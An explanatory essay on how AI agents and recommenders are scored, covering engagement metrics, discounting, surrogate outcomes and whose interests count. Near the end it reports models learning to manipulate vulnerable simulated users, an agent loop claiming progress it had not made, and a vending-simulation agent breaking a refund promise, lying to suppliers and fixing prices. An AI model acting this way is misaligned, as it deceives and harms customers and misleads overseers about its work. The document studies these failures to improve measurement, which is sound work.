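Subscription services care about engagement too. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) models the choices of two million American Netflix users. It estimates that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix went back to the kind of recommender it used ten years earlier, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles, and by 16% if it recommended random ones. The paper also cites evidence that engagement strongly predicts customers' long-term satisfaction and whether they keep subscribing. But the researchers, nearly all of them Netflix employees, decline to make precise claims about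 how much the recommendations are worth to users.

Engagement leaves out regret, so somebody who watches videos until two in the morning looks like a satisfied user even if they regret it the next day. Engagement can also leave out the burden of following a recommendation, such as the drive to a restaurant across town. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose subtracting that burden from the benefit. Engagement also leaves out anyone who is affected by a post but never sees it.

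### When more engagement means less value

A party guest who empties a bowl of crisps may want more, or may wish the host would take the bowl away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of people who do things they don't want to do. The platform in the model is meant only to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it assumes that they want whatever they consume.

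The user sees posts one at a time. An impulsive side of the mind reacts to each post at once, while a considered side decides whether the visit is worthwhile. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered side's preferences as the user's real ones. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a post to the considered side while it is still interested.
- W is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one post takes.
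- q is the chance, after each post, that the considered side still wants another.
- p is the chance that a post triggers an impulse to see one more, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

The user wants to see N = 1 ÷ (1 − q) posts on average, and gains v − W from each. Once the considered side has had enough, the user stays for as long as the impulse lasts. That adds an average of M = p ÷ (1 − p) unwanted posts, each of which costs W. Therefore:

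engagement = N + M

value to the user = N × (v − W) − M × W

Each additional post raises engagement by 1. A wanted post also raises value by v − W, while an unwanted post lowers it by W. If a whole visit would have negative value, the user stays away and both totals are zero.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the user wants 10 posts. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its posts more moreish.

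| Moreishness (p) | Posts viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement peaks when p is 10/11, where the user views 20 posts and gets no value from the visit. If the platform goes past that point, the user quits altogether. A company that had seen engagement rise at every earlier step would find this hard to explain.

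The platform can't detect the problem from session length. If it had instead raised q to 0.95 with no moreishness, the user would also have viewed 20 posts, but would have wanted all of them and gained 20.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best available content for only two reasons: it is more moreish, or it holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. A series of instructional videos can do the latter when one short video would have been enough. If W is 1 per video, 5 videos worth 3 each give the user a total of 10 after subtracting W, while 10 videos worth 1.5 each give only 5, even if the user never acts on impulse.

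They also prove that maximising engagement works well when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose moreishness, p, never exceeds 0.1, value, v, always stays within 0.05 of 2, and the best feed would hold the user for 10 posts. If the platform maximises engagement, the user then loses at most about 1.2 out of a possible value of roughly 10.

Keeping some moreishness can be better for the user than removing it all, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable. If v rises with moreishness as v = 2 + 0.4p, the user does best when p is 0.5, with a value of 11 instead of 10.

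The same applies to features that interrupt the feed. In the model, mixing two kinds of content averages their properties. Suppose one item in ten is a reminder to take a break. The reminders have no value and no moreishness but leave q unchanged. In the feed with p at 0.9, they cut the session from 19 items to about 14 and raise its value from 1 to 3.7. In the feed with no moreishness, they lower the session's value from 10 to 8.

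The model optimistically assumes that users correctly predict what a visit is worth, so nobody in it keeps returning to a feed that leaves them worse off on average. Real people who underestimate how long they will stay might do so. The model also treats users' considered preferences as right by definition, although someone might be glad that an impulse led them to a funny video.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

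*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a timeline that showed the newest posts first. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results they like. The engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to the other political side.

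Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. As Milli and colleagues had reported in a 2023 preprint, users also did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose for them. The researchers then tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have given people more posts that agreed with their views.

This is direct evidence that engagement and stated preference can differ, at least for political tweets. The study measured reactions to posts, so it doesn't establish that the algorithm made anyone more hostile in the long run. To find that out, researchers have to change people's feeds and see whether their attitudes change.

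### An experiment with five alternative rankings

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, did this for 9,386 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on desktop computers. The researchers randomly assigned each person either to a control group, which kept the platforms' own rankings, or to one of five alternatives:

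- **Uprank Bridging** moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moves down posts and comments that contain things like insults, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaces political posts with surprising ones, such as a well-known liberal expressing scepticism about immigration.
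- **Diverse Approval** replaces political and social posts with ones that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
- **Add News** inserts posts from 95 reliable news sources with a range of political leanings.

The two Uprank rankings are themselves weighted sums. Uprank Bridging averages six scores for constructive qualities. The version that also downranks toxic posts starts with that average, then subtracts half the average score for manipulative qualities, such as fearmongering, and half the average score for toxic ones, such as insults. Suppose a post averages 0.6 for constructive qualities, 0.5 for manipulative ones and 0.3 for toxic ones. Its total is 0.6 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.2, so it ranks below a bland post that averages 0.3 for constructive qualities and 0 for the rest. Under Uprank Bridging alone, it would rank above the bland post.

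These scores also have validity problems. The researchers dropped a nuance score because it mostly reflected comment length, and a profanity score because it flagged too many constructive comments.

The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, but three of the rankings didn't start until October. The main outcome was affective polarisation, which is how much more people like their own party's supporters than the other party's. Stray and colleagues measured it by asking people how warmly they felt towards each side, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how comfortable they were with having friends on each side.

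Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect. The gap in warmth, which averaged about 40 points, shrank by about 1.5. Stray and colleagues point out that this would reverse around two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. However, the 95% confidence interval for this change runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of about 0.1, so it could be due to chance. The evidence for a change in the combined index is stronger, with a p-value of about 0.02.

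Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, support for political violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. The result for well-being is precise enough to make a change of more than about 0.04 standard deviations in either direction unlikely. The result for news knowledge is less precise and is compatible with a fall of 0.11.

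Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues asked them, for instance, whether they had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. The evidence for this decline is stronger than the evidence for the fall in polarisation. The study had ten planned main outcomes, and the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. After the simplest correction for this, the decline in user experience remains significant, but the fall in polarisation does not.

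The table shows each ranking's effects compared with the control group. Polarisation and user experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. Asterisks mark results with a p-value below 0.05.

| Ranking | Polarisation | User experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
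| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Stray and colleagues also report that the five rankings together reduced daily time by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. These figures are almost identical to those for the two Uprank rankings alone, and the researchers don't explain why. A simple average of the five rankings would give an increase of only 0.13 minutes on X, so the separate figures are a safer guide.

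The rankings might have larger effects if a platform adopted them. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, and changing one person's feed doesn't change what others post. Stray and colleagues expect that politicians and journalists would write more constructively if the ranking rewarded it, which is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

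Four of the five rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook, but four of the five increased it on X. One might have expected reductions on both, since platforms constantly run experiments to raise engagement and these rankings were designed for another purpose. The largest increase on X was only 0.48 minutes a day, but that was about 16% of the roughly 3 minutes participants averaged there.

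The researchers conclude that platforms are not necessarily on the Pareto front between what is good for business and what is good for society. If a feed is below the front, the company can improve both at once. The best candidate is Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which reduced polarisation without a significant change in user experience or in total time across the three platforms. The confidence interval for its effect on total time runs from a loss of about 0.34 minutes a day to a gain of 0.23. The average was 8.6 minutes, so a loss of up to 4% remains possible, which would matter to a company with billions of dollars in advertising revenue.

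The study changed each participant's ranking on all three platforms at once, so the fall in polarisation may not have come from the change on X. X may also be optimising something other than time spent, such as advertising revenue, which the study did not measure.

More engagement didn't always mean a better experience. People who were given the Challenging Stereotypes ranking took about 11% more actions, such as likes and shares, across the three platforms, but reported significantly worse experiences. A team that measured only engagement would have considered the ranking a success.

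The results count against the claim that making feeds less divisive always reduces engagement, but they don't show that platforms can avoid every trade-off. Add News reduced polarisation about as much as Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did, but it also made users' experience worse. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own summary, suggests two explanations. The team had not tested its rankings on users beforehand, so better versions might avoid the problem. Or news about the other side may be unpleasant to read, in which case the trade-off is real.

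### The case against asking people

If engagement is a poor guide to what people want, a platform could ask them and rank posts by their answers, but collecting answers is expensive. Stray and colleagues spent more than $400,000 on recruitment and had to contact over 250,000 people. They also put survey questions into participants' feeds, about one a week. This gave them roughly 10,800 answers to analyse, while the extension recorded 84 million likes, shares and other actions. A platform has a far larger audience, but it also has to choose among far more posts than it could ask about.

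Answers can also be misleading. Some people ask for documentaries because they think they ought to watch them, but then watch and enjoy comedies. People who answer surveys may differ from those who ignore them. Even honest answers reflect only the user's own interests. Milli and colleagues' alternative ranking may have given people more of what they already agreed with. Add News was one of only two rankings that clearly reduced polarisation, but its participants reported worse experiences, so a platform that ranked purely by user satisfaction might have rejected it.

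Asking about regret has a similar limitation. A platform can compare how long people want to spend on it with how long they do spend, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model the difference equals the number of unwanted posts. But people who never visit have no regrets, so a platform that minimises regret could remove content they would have valued.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check engagement rather than replace it. If changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction, the platform can keep using its behavioural data, but if they lower satisfaction, it should rely on engagement less. The platform can also compare satisfaction across sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming, and the platform could help people stop sooner. These checks need far fewer answers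 than ranking every post by survey, though they still depend on people answering accurately.

### Jobs people like and jobs they can get

Job websites face a different conflict, because how much a job seeker would like a job may differ greatly from how likely they are to get it. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised field experiments on this conflict, run with the French public employment service.

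In their model, a job seeker applies only if the job is good enough to justify the effort and the risk of rejection. Let U be how much the person would value the job and h the chance that an application succeeds. The lowest value that makes applying worthwhile is:

U* = a + c ÷ h

Here a reflects the person's other prospects, and c combines the cost of applying with the cost of being turned down. When h is small, the person has to make many applications for each success, so the job must be better to be worth the trouble. The surplus is Δ = U − U*, and the benefit of showing someone the vacancy is:

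benefit = h × σ × ln(1 + e^(Δ/σ))

The constant σ measures how much individual tastes vary in ways the recommender can't predict. The table compares three jobs when a is 0 and both c and σ are 1.

| Job | Value if hired (U) | Chance of success (h) | Chance of applying | Benefit of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream job | 13 | 10% | 95% | 0.30 |
| Compromise | 4 | 50% | 88% | 1.06 |
| Safe job | 1.75 | 80% | 62% | 0.78 |

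A recommender that ranks jobs by how much people like them puts the dream job first, while one that ranks by the chance of success puts the safe job first. A compromise between the two jobs is best for the job seeker. A recommender that predicts applications also puts the dream job first, because people apply whenever the expected gain is positive, however small.

In one experiment, Bied and colleagues compared two existing job recommenders with combinations of the two. One recommender was based on job seekers' stated preferences and the other on predicted hires. Job seekers responded better to the combinations. This is evidence against relying on stated preferences alone, even when people have good reason to answer carefully.

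The researchers then designed two more recommenders and tested them against the originals in another experiment. One predicted applications, and the other approximated the benefit formula by combining information on preferences, applications and hiring. Both did substantially better than the originals, especially on clicks and applications.

Clicks and applications measure behaviour rather than benefit, so Bied and colleagues also used the experimental data to estimate how much each recommender would benefit job seekers. The recommender based on the formula had the highest estimated benefit, close to the theoretical optimum, but the one that predicted applications was only slightly behind. Behaviour was therefore a fairly good guide to people's interests in this setting. One likely reason is that applying for a job takes effort, so people seldom do it on impulse, whereas they can scroll to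 another post without deciding anything.

The estimated benefit depends on the model, which assumes that job seekers know their chances of being hired. Someone who overestimates those chances will apply for too many dream jobs, and a recommender that learns from those applications will keep suggesting them. The experiments compared designs but did not measure what would happen if the whole country used one of them. If a recommender sent thousands of people to the same attractive vacancy, each person's chance of getting it would fall.

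## Short-term and long-term performance

Russell and Norvig warn against judging a vacuum cleaner by its first hour of work, because that rewards agents that start fast and do little afterwards. Suppose one robot cleans 60 square metres in the first hour of an eight-hour shift and then stops, while another cleans 20 square metres every hour. The first robot is ahead after one hour, but the second catches up after three and has cleaned 160 square metres by the end of the shift. Russell and Norvig prefer to measure performance over the long run, which for them could mean a single shift or an agent's whole life. The ranking may change again depending on which of these periods the designer chooses.

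### Three ways to add up a score over time

The simplest method is to add up the rewards over a fixed period of T steps:

fixed-period total = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

An agent that maximises its total score up to step T has no incentive to account for anything that happens afterwards. For example, an autonomous taxi scored by the month would skip an oil change on the last day, because the benefit would come after the scoring period ends.

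A discounted sum has no end date, but each step counts for less than the one before. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1:

discounted sum = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

An agent that earns one point per step forever gets a discounted sum of 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. Engineers use this figure as a rough guide to how many steps ahead an agent looks. If γ applies to each hour of the cleaning shift, the steady robot gets a higher discounted sum than the fast starter when γ is above about 0.68.

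The third method is the long-run average, which is the reward per step as the number of steps grows without limit:

long-run average = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) ÷ T, as T → ∞

Average performance over an unlimited time treats every step equally, but no finite stretch of time affects it. A taxi that crashed every day for ten years and then drove perfectly forever would have a perfect average. The measure suits a machine, such as a pump, that runs for a long time in stable conditions, but it is a poor choice when early mistakes do lasting harm.

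### What a discount factor decides

Suppose an agent can have 1 point now or 10 points after 30 steps. The later reward is worth 10 × γ³⁰ today.

| Discount factor | Value today of 10 points after 30 steps | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 1 point now |
| 0.926 | about 1 | Either |
| 0.99 | 7.4 | 10 points later |

The effect of a discount factor γ depends on the length of a time step. If a car makes ten decisions a second and γ is 0.99, a crash one minute away counts for 0.24% as much as a crash now. Doubling the number of decisions per second without changing γ reduces this to about 0.0006%. At ten decisions a second, γ has to be about 0.9988 for a crash one minute away to count half as much as one now.

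Discounting sometimes reflects what people want. A company may prefer a dollar today to a dollar later because it can invest the dollar. Uncertainty about survival can also justify discounting. If a run has a 1% chance of ending after each step, its expected total reward equals the discounted sum with γ = 0.99. Discounting harm to people is more contentious. A designer who discounts by 5% a year treats an injury 50 years from now as about 8% as bad as the same injury today, and neither investment returns nor uncertainty about survival obviously supports that.

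Engineers also discount because it makes learning easier. Distant rewards depend on many chance events, so estimates of them are noisy, and a lower γ gives those rewards less weight. That is no reason to put the discount in the performance measure, because a team can train agents with several discount factors and keep the agent with the highest total undiscounted reward.

Even a discount chosen for convenience affects behaviour. An agent that learns perfectly with γ at 0.9 will take the 1 point now. If its owner wanted the largest total, that choice loses 9 points, and more training won't recover them.

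### Steady and erratic agents

In a later edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig compare a robot that always does a mediocre cleaning job with one that cleans energetically but takes long breaks. Both can produce the same average cleanliness. Russell and Norvig call the choice between them a deep philosophical question, liken it to choosing between a safe, humdrum life and a reckless one of highs and lows, and leave it to the reader.

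Whether a steady or an erratic cleaning robot is better depends on what the floor is used for. Suppose the steady robot keeps the floor 50% clean all day, while the erratic one keeps it 100% clean for half the day and 0% clean for the other half. A laboratory that can work only when the floor is at least 90% clean gets half a day's work with the erratic robot and none with the steady one. A nursery that has to close when the floor is less than 40% clean would choose the steady robot.

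Average cleanliness is a fair summary only if each extra percentage point is worth the same at every level and time of day. Time of day can matter because a dirty floor bothers nobody in an office that is empty at night. If the worth of a percentage point varies, the owner should value the floor's condition at each moment and then average those values. The taxi example also depended on this order, which decided whether a coin toss between two policies was as good as a compromise.

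It is harder to judge how good a life is than how clean a floor is. A person who has bad years may also enjoy good ones, and might think the good years make up for the bad. Russell and Norvig also ask about an economy in which some people live in plenty and others are very poor. The people who are poor in that economy are not the ones who enjoy the plenty, so the same answer doesn't necessarily apply.

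Variation can also be a problem in itself. A taxi that always takes 20 minutes is easier to plan around than one that takes either 5 or 35, although both average 20. Evaluators can show this difference by reporting the spread and the worst day alongside the average.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Most companies don't wait long enough to measure long-term performance directly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The platforms' experiments typically last between three days and three months, but the companies care about results over quarters or years. They therefore rely on surrogates, early measurements that predict a later outcome. Cancer researchers do the same when they use tumour size to predict survival.

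Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several surrogates into one prediction. They need two sets of data. The experiment records who got the treatment and what happened early on, but not the late outcome. A separate set of records covers the early and late outcomes of other people, but not who got the treatment. From these records, researchers learn to predict the late outcome Y from the early outcomes S and background facts X:

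surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the averages of the treated and untreated groups.

Suppose a school district wants to know whether smaller classes help pupils graduate. In its experiment, smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra point in maths is associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a 1 percentage point higher chance. The estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

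The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Among people with the same background, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy.** For people with the same background and early outcomes, knowing who got the treatment says nothing more about the late outcome.
- **Comparability.** Early outcomes predict late ones in the same way in both sets of data. The World Bank's Development Impact blog suggests worrying about this if, for example, the experiment took place in Guatemala and the records come from Mexico.

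Surrogacy is hard to defend because the data can't test it, since neither dataset includes both the treatment and the late outcome, and because smaller classes might improve skills that test scores miss. If surrogacy fails and the late outcome can take any value, the data are consistent with an effect of any size. Researchers can narrow this range by assuming a limit, c, on how much the late outcome differs between treated and untreated people with the same background and early outcomes. If the other two assumptions hold, the true effect is then within c of the estimate, apart from sampling error. In the school example, smaller classes must help if c is below 4 percentage points.

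Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. A randomised trial in Riverside followed 5,445 people for nine years and found that the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them using records of 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, their estimate came close to the nine-year result and had a 35% smaller standard error.

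The result is encouraging because the programme's effect shrank over time, so anyone who assumed the early effect would last would have overestimated the long-term effect. But the test was fairly easy because the outcome was an average over 36 quarters, including the six that the researchers used for the prediction. All the data also came from one programme in one state. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of surrogates that have worked across many studies.

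The index has a smaller standard error because it excludes noise from later changes in people's lives that early outcomes don't predict. But the experts at the 2026 workshop warned that the resulting narrow confidence intervals don't account for the risk that the assumptions are wrong.

### When the surrogate improves and the outcome worsens

Suppose a platform starts sending daily notifications, and users each make two more visits in the first week. The platform uses first-week visits as a surrogate for retention after a year. In past data, each extra visit is associated with a 3 percentage point higher chance that a user stays for the year, so the platform predicts a gain of 6 points. But most of that association exists because keen users both visit often and stay. An extra visit raises the chance of staying by only 0.5 points, so two add 1 point. The notifications also annoy people, which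 lowers the chance by 3 points. Retention therefore falls by 2 points even though visits increase.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The example includes both of its usual causes: a hidden factor that affects both early and late outcomes, and a treatment effect that bypasses the surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that the hidden factor can make the surrogate misleading even when the treatment affects late outcomes only through early ones.

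Sigerson and colleagues list several real reversals:

- Facebook filtered out less relevant notifications. Users spent less time on the platform at first, but more after a year.
- Facebook removed some quality checks from the feeds of a random group of users, including its checks for clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures. After two years, they were less active.
- YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and risen after three months.
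- Bing deliberately made its search results worse. Users put more effort into refining their searches but gradually came back less often.

Most participants in the workshop nevertheless considered such reversals between short-term and long-term results rare, and thought that published work exaggerates them because they are interesting. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that about 79% of the two-month estimates were not statistically significant, which makes agreement easy. Of every 100 changes that Netflix would have launched on the two-month results, the two-week surrogate index would have picked 65, along with about 17 changes that Netflix would not have launched on those results.

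Two months is also too short to detect a reversal like the one that followed the removal of Facebook's quality checks. Workshop participants acknowledged that there is little systematic public evidence and that companies tend to run long experiments only on their most important changes. Their claim that reversals are rare is therefore plausible for routine changes but weaker for changes to content quality, where several of the known reversals occurred.

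Short-term results can be badly wrong about the size of an effect even when they show the right direction. On social media, changes to ranking can take about a month to reach half their long-run effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its long-run level exponentially, a one-week experiment captures only about 15% of the long-run effect.

### How Google measured ad blindness

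Suppose a search engine shows 20% more ads and at first earns 20% more. If users gradually become 25% less likely to click on an ad, revenue ends up 10% below where it started, since 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9. A short experiment would show only the initial gain, so the change would look profitable.

Google's researchers called this learned tendency to ignore ads "ads blindness". In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain that running a longer experiment was not enough to measure it, because the immediate effect of showing more ads varied with the season and with other system updates, which could hide a slow change in users' habits.

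They solved this by giving both groups the same ads after the experiment ended. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what users had learned. To avoid waiting until the end, they also ran a second experiment with the new ads on a different random set of users each day. On any given day, this group and the main group saw the same ads, but only the main group had been seeing them for weeks. (Strictly, Google tracked browser cookies rather than people.)

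Across ten changes to Google's ads system, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they had seen. Google used these findings to reduce the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and reported that this benefited both users and the business.

This is Google's own account, but the company probably would not have made a decision as expensive as cutting ads by half if it had doubted the result. The studies usually lasted about three months, which may have been too short. Sigerson and colleagues cite a later experiment at Pandora, the music streaming service, in which the effects of showing more ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

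### Learning surrogates from past experiments

Records of ordinary use tend to make surrogates look better than they are, because keen users score highly both early and late. The workshop's experts preferred to learn from past experiments. An early measure is a promising surrogate if the experiments that raised it most also raised the late outcome most.

Chance can produce the same pattern. If a treatment group happens to include more keen users, its early and late scores will both be higher, even if the treatment did nothing. Shuffling users at random into fake treatment groups still produces a strong relationship between early and late "effects". One remedy is to split each experiment's users randomly into two halves and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. A chance excess of keen users in one half then doesn't affect the measurement in the other.

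Companies also have few long experiments. They need at least as many as the index has surrogates, and they usually stop experiments that go badly, so they know less about how surrogates behave when a change does harm. Surrogates learned from one kind of change may not work for another. A team might find that activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60 days, and then send everyone a notification every seventh day. The surrogate would rise, but it would no longer predict much. Other proxies also fail in this way once people optimize for them.

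Newer methods relax some of the assumptions. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) combines many experiments with small effects and allows for surrogates that miss part of the effect. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adapts Athey and colleagues' method to cases where hidden factors affect both early and late outcomes. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) uses all of a company's experiments to infer long-term effects.

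More elaborate methods don't always lead to better decisions. Sigerson and colleagues report that the early value of the outcome itself is often hard to beat, and that managers distrust an index when nobody can explain why it moved. However, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a case where early values did poorly. It compares ways of choosing which customers to target in order to raise revenue over 18 months. Choosing by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing approach, while a surrogate index gave results close to those based on actual 18-month revenue. The comparison between the index and actual revenue had little statistical power, so the index could still have been noticeably worse.

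### A sleep campaign that kept people up

Surrogates and short experiments become less reliable when the agent learns from the people in the experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms in spring 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

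During the campaign, use between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. The reminder was a single clip that usually lasted less than 30 seconds, and only about 18% of the treated group received it. The implied effect on people who received it because of the campaign was therefore much larger, at 93% more night-time use. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, by contrast, reminders to take a break shorten a session.

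The effects lasted long after the platform stopped promoting the videos. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The reminders produced new data on these users, and the recommender adjusted their feeds.

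Changes in the feeds support this explanation. Over the following eight weeks, the share of gaming videos rose by about 4% and that of anime by 2.5%, while the share of videos about books fell by 2.4%. The categories that gained most were generally popular with fans of celebrity content. The campaign had no detectable effect on live streams, which the boosted ranking system doesn't choose, so users probably hadn't just become fonder of the platform.

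The evidence is not conclusive. Users also watched a larger share of what the recommender offered in almost every category, and the researchers can't fully rule out that the users themselves changed. They also cite larger effects among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

If the explanation is right, the treatment may also have affected the control group, because the recommender learns partly from data pooled across users. Some of what it learned from the treated group could have changed everyone's feed, in which case the measured effects are too small. Running the experiment for longer would not fix this, and would allow more time for the control group's feeds to change.

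### Is a longer horizon a cure?

A longer horizon would capture many of the late effects in these studies, but it also gives an agent more time to benefit from changing what people want. Suppose a user gets 6 points of enjoyment a day from chess videos and 2 from political rants. If she sees only rants for 30 days, she comes to like them and then gets 8 points a day from them.

| Feed | Total after 30 days | After 90 days | After 365 days |
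|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 180 | 540 | 2,190 |
| Rants | 60 | 540 | 2,740 |

A recommender scored over a month would show the user chess, while one scored over a year would show her rants. The year of rants is worth only 730 points by her original tastes but 2,920 by her new ones. A longer horizon doesn't settle which tastes count, so the designer has to decide. A short horizon isn't a general solution either, because the same numbers could apply to a language course that is dull for a month and rewarding for years, and few people would object to a recommender that suggested one.

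*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a general model of this problem. It shows that training methods that treat people's preferences as fixed can reward an agent for changing those preferences in ways people don't want. Shortening the agent's horizon only partly helps. The paper also compares eight definitions of what the agent should aim for and finds that each either allows unwanted influence or makes the agent too cautious.

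In later experiments, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others well, so the harm would barely change an average over all users.

A more basic problem with agents that work alone for long periods is whether they are making any progress. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an AI agent repeatedly revise its work and compared the agent's verdicts with the responses of simulated users. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of the rounds brought no measured gain. The pilot was small, but it supports Russell and Norvig's case for an outside standard.

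In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is the money in its account at the end. The agent can't raise that score by claiming to have done well. It has to keep ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers for months.

In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in a simulated shop, compared with about $5,500 for the previous best model. Some of the conduct behind the higher score would be unacceptable in a real shop. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers to get lower prices. In a version of the test where several agents competed, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices.

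The model's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, so this isn't strong evidence of how it would treat real customers. It is better evidence about the measure, which covered a full year but counted only money. Withholding a refund lowers the score only if the resulting lost sales cost the business more than the refund before the year ends. A ten-year test would give the agent more reason to be honest if cheated customers stopped buying, but not if they never found out.

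## Whose interests the measure expresses

The vending machine test left the customers' interests out of the score. To include the interests of such people, a designer has to decide who counts, find out what they want, combine their answers and check the result against their judgement. The choices at each step can change which agent scores highest.

### Deciding who counts

Suppose a taxi company has three policies for one district. Under Direct, its cars take the shortest route, through residential streets, at normal speed. Under Main Roads, they avoid those streets and take longer. Under Slow, they drive the shortest route very slowly, which takes the longest. Passengers want a quick trip, residents want no fast traffic outside their homes, and cyclists, who mostly ride on the main roads, want cars to stay off those roads or at least drive slowly.

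| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Direct | Main Roads | Slow |
| Residents | Main Roads | Slow | Direct |
| Cyclists | Slow | Direct | Main Roads |

A company that asks only its passengers will choose Direct. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) distinguishes the people who build, regulate, profit from or use a system from the people it affects. He expects the most serious conflicts where these groups don't overlap, as with a cyclist who never takes a taxi.

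412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh, had to make this choice for a real system. It collects surplus food from shops and canteens, and volunteers drive the food to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff matched donations to recipients by hand, each sometimes handling more than 100 a day, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (*WeBuildAI*, 2019) spent a year helping donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff build an algorithm that ranks the possible recipients of each donation.

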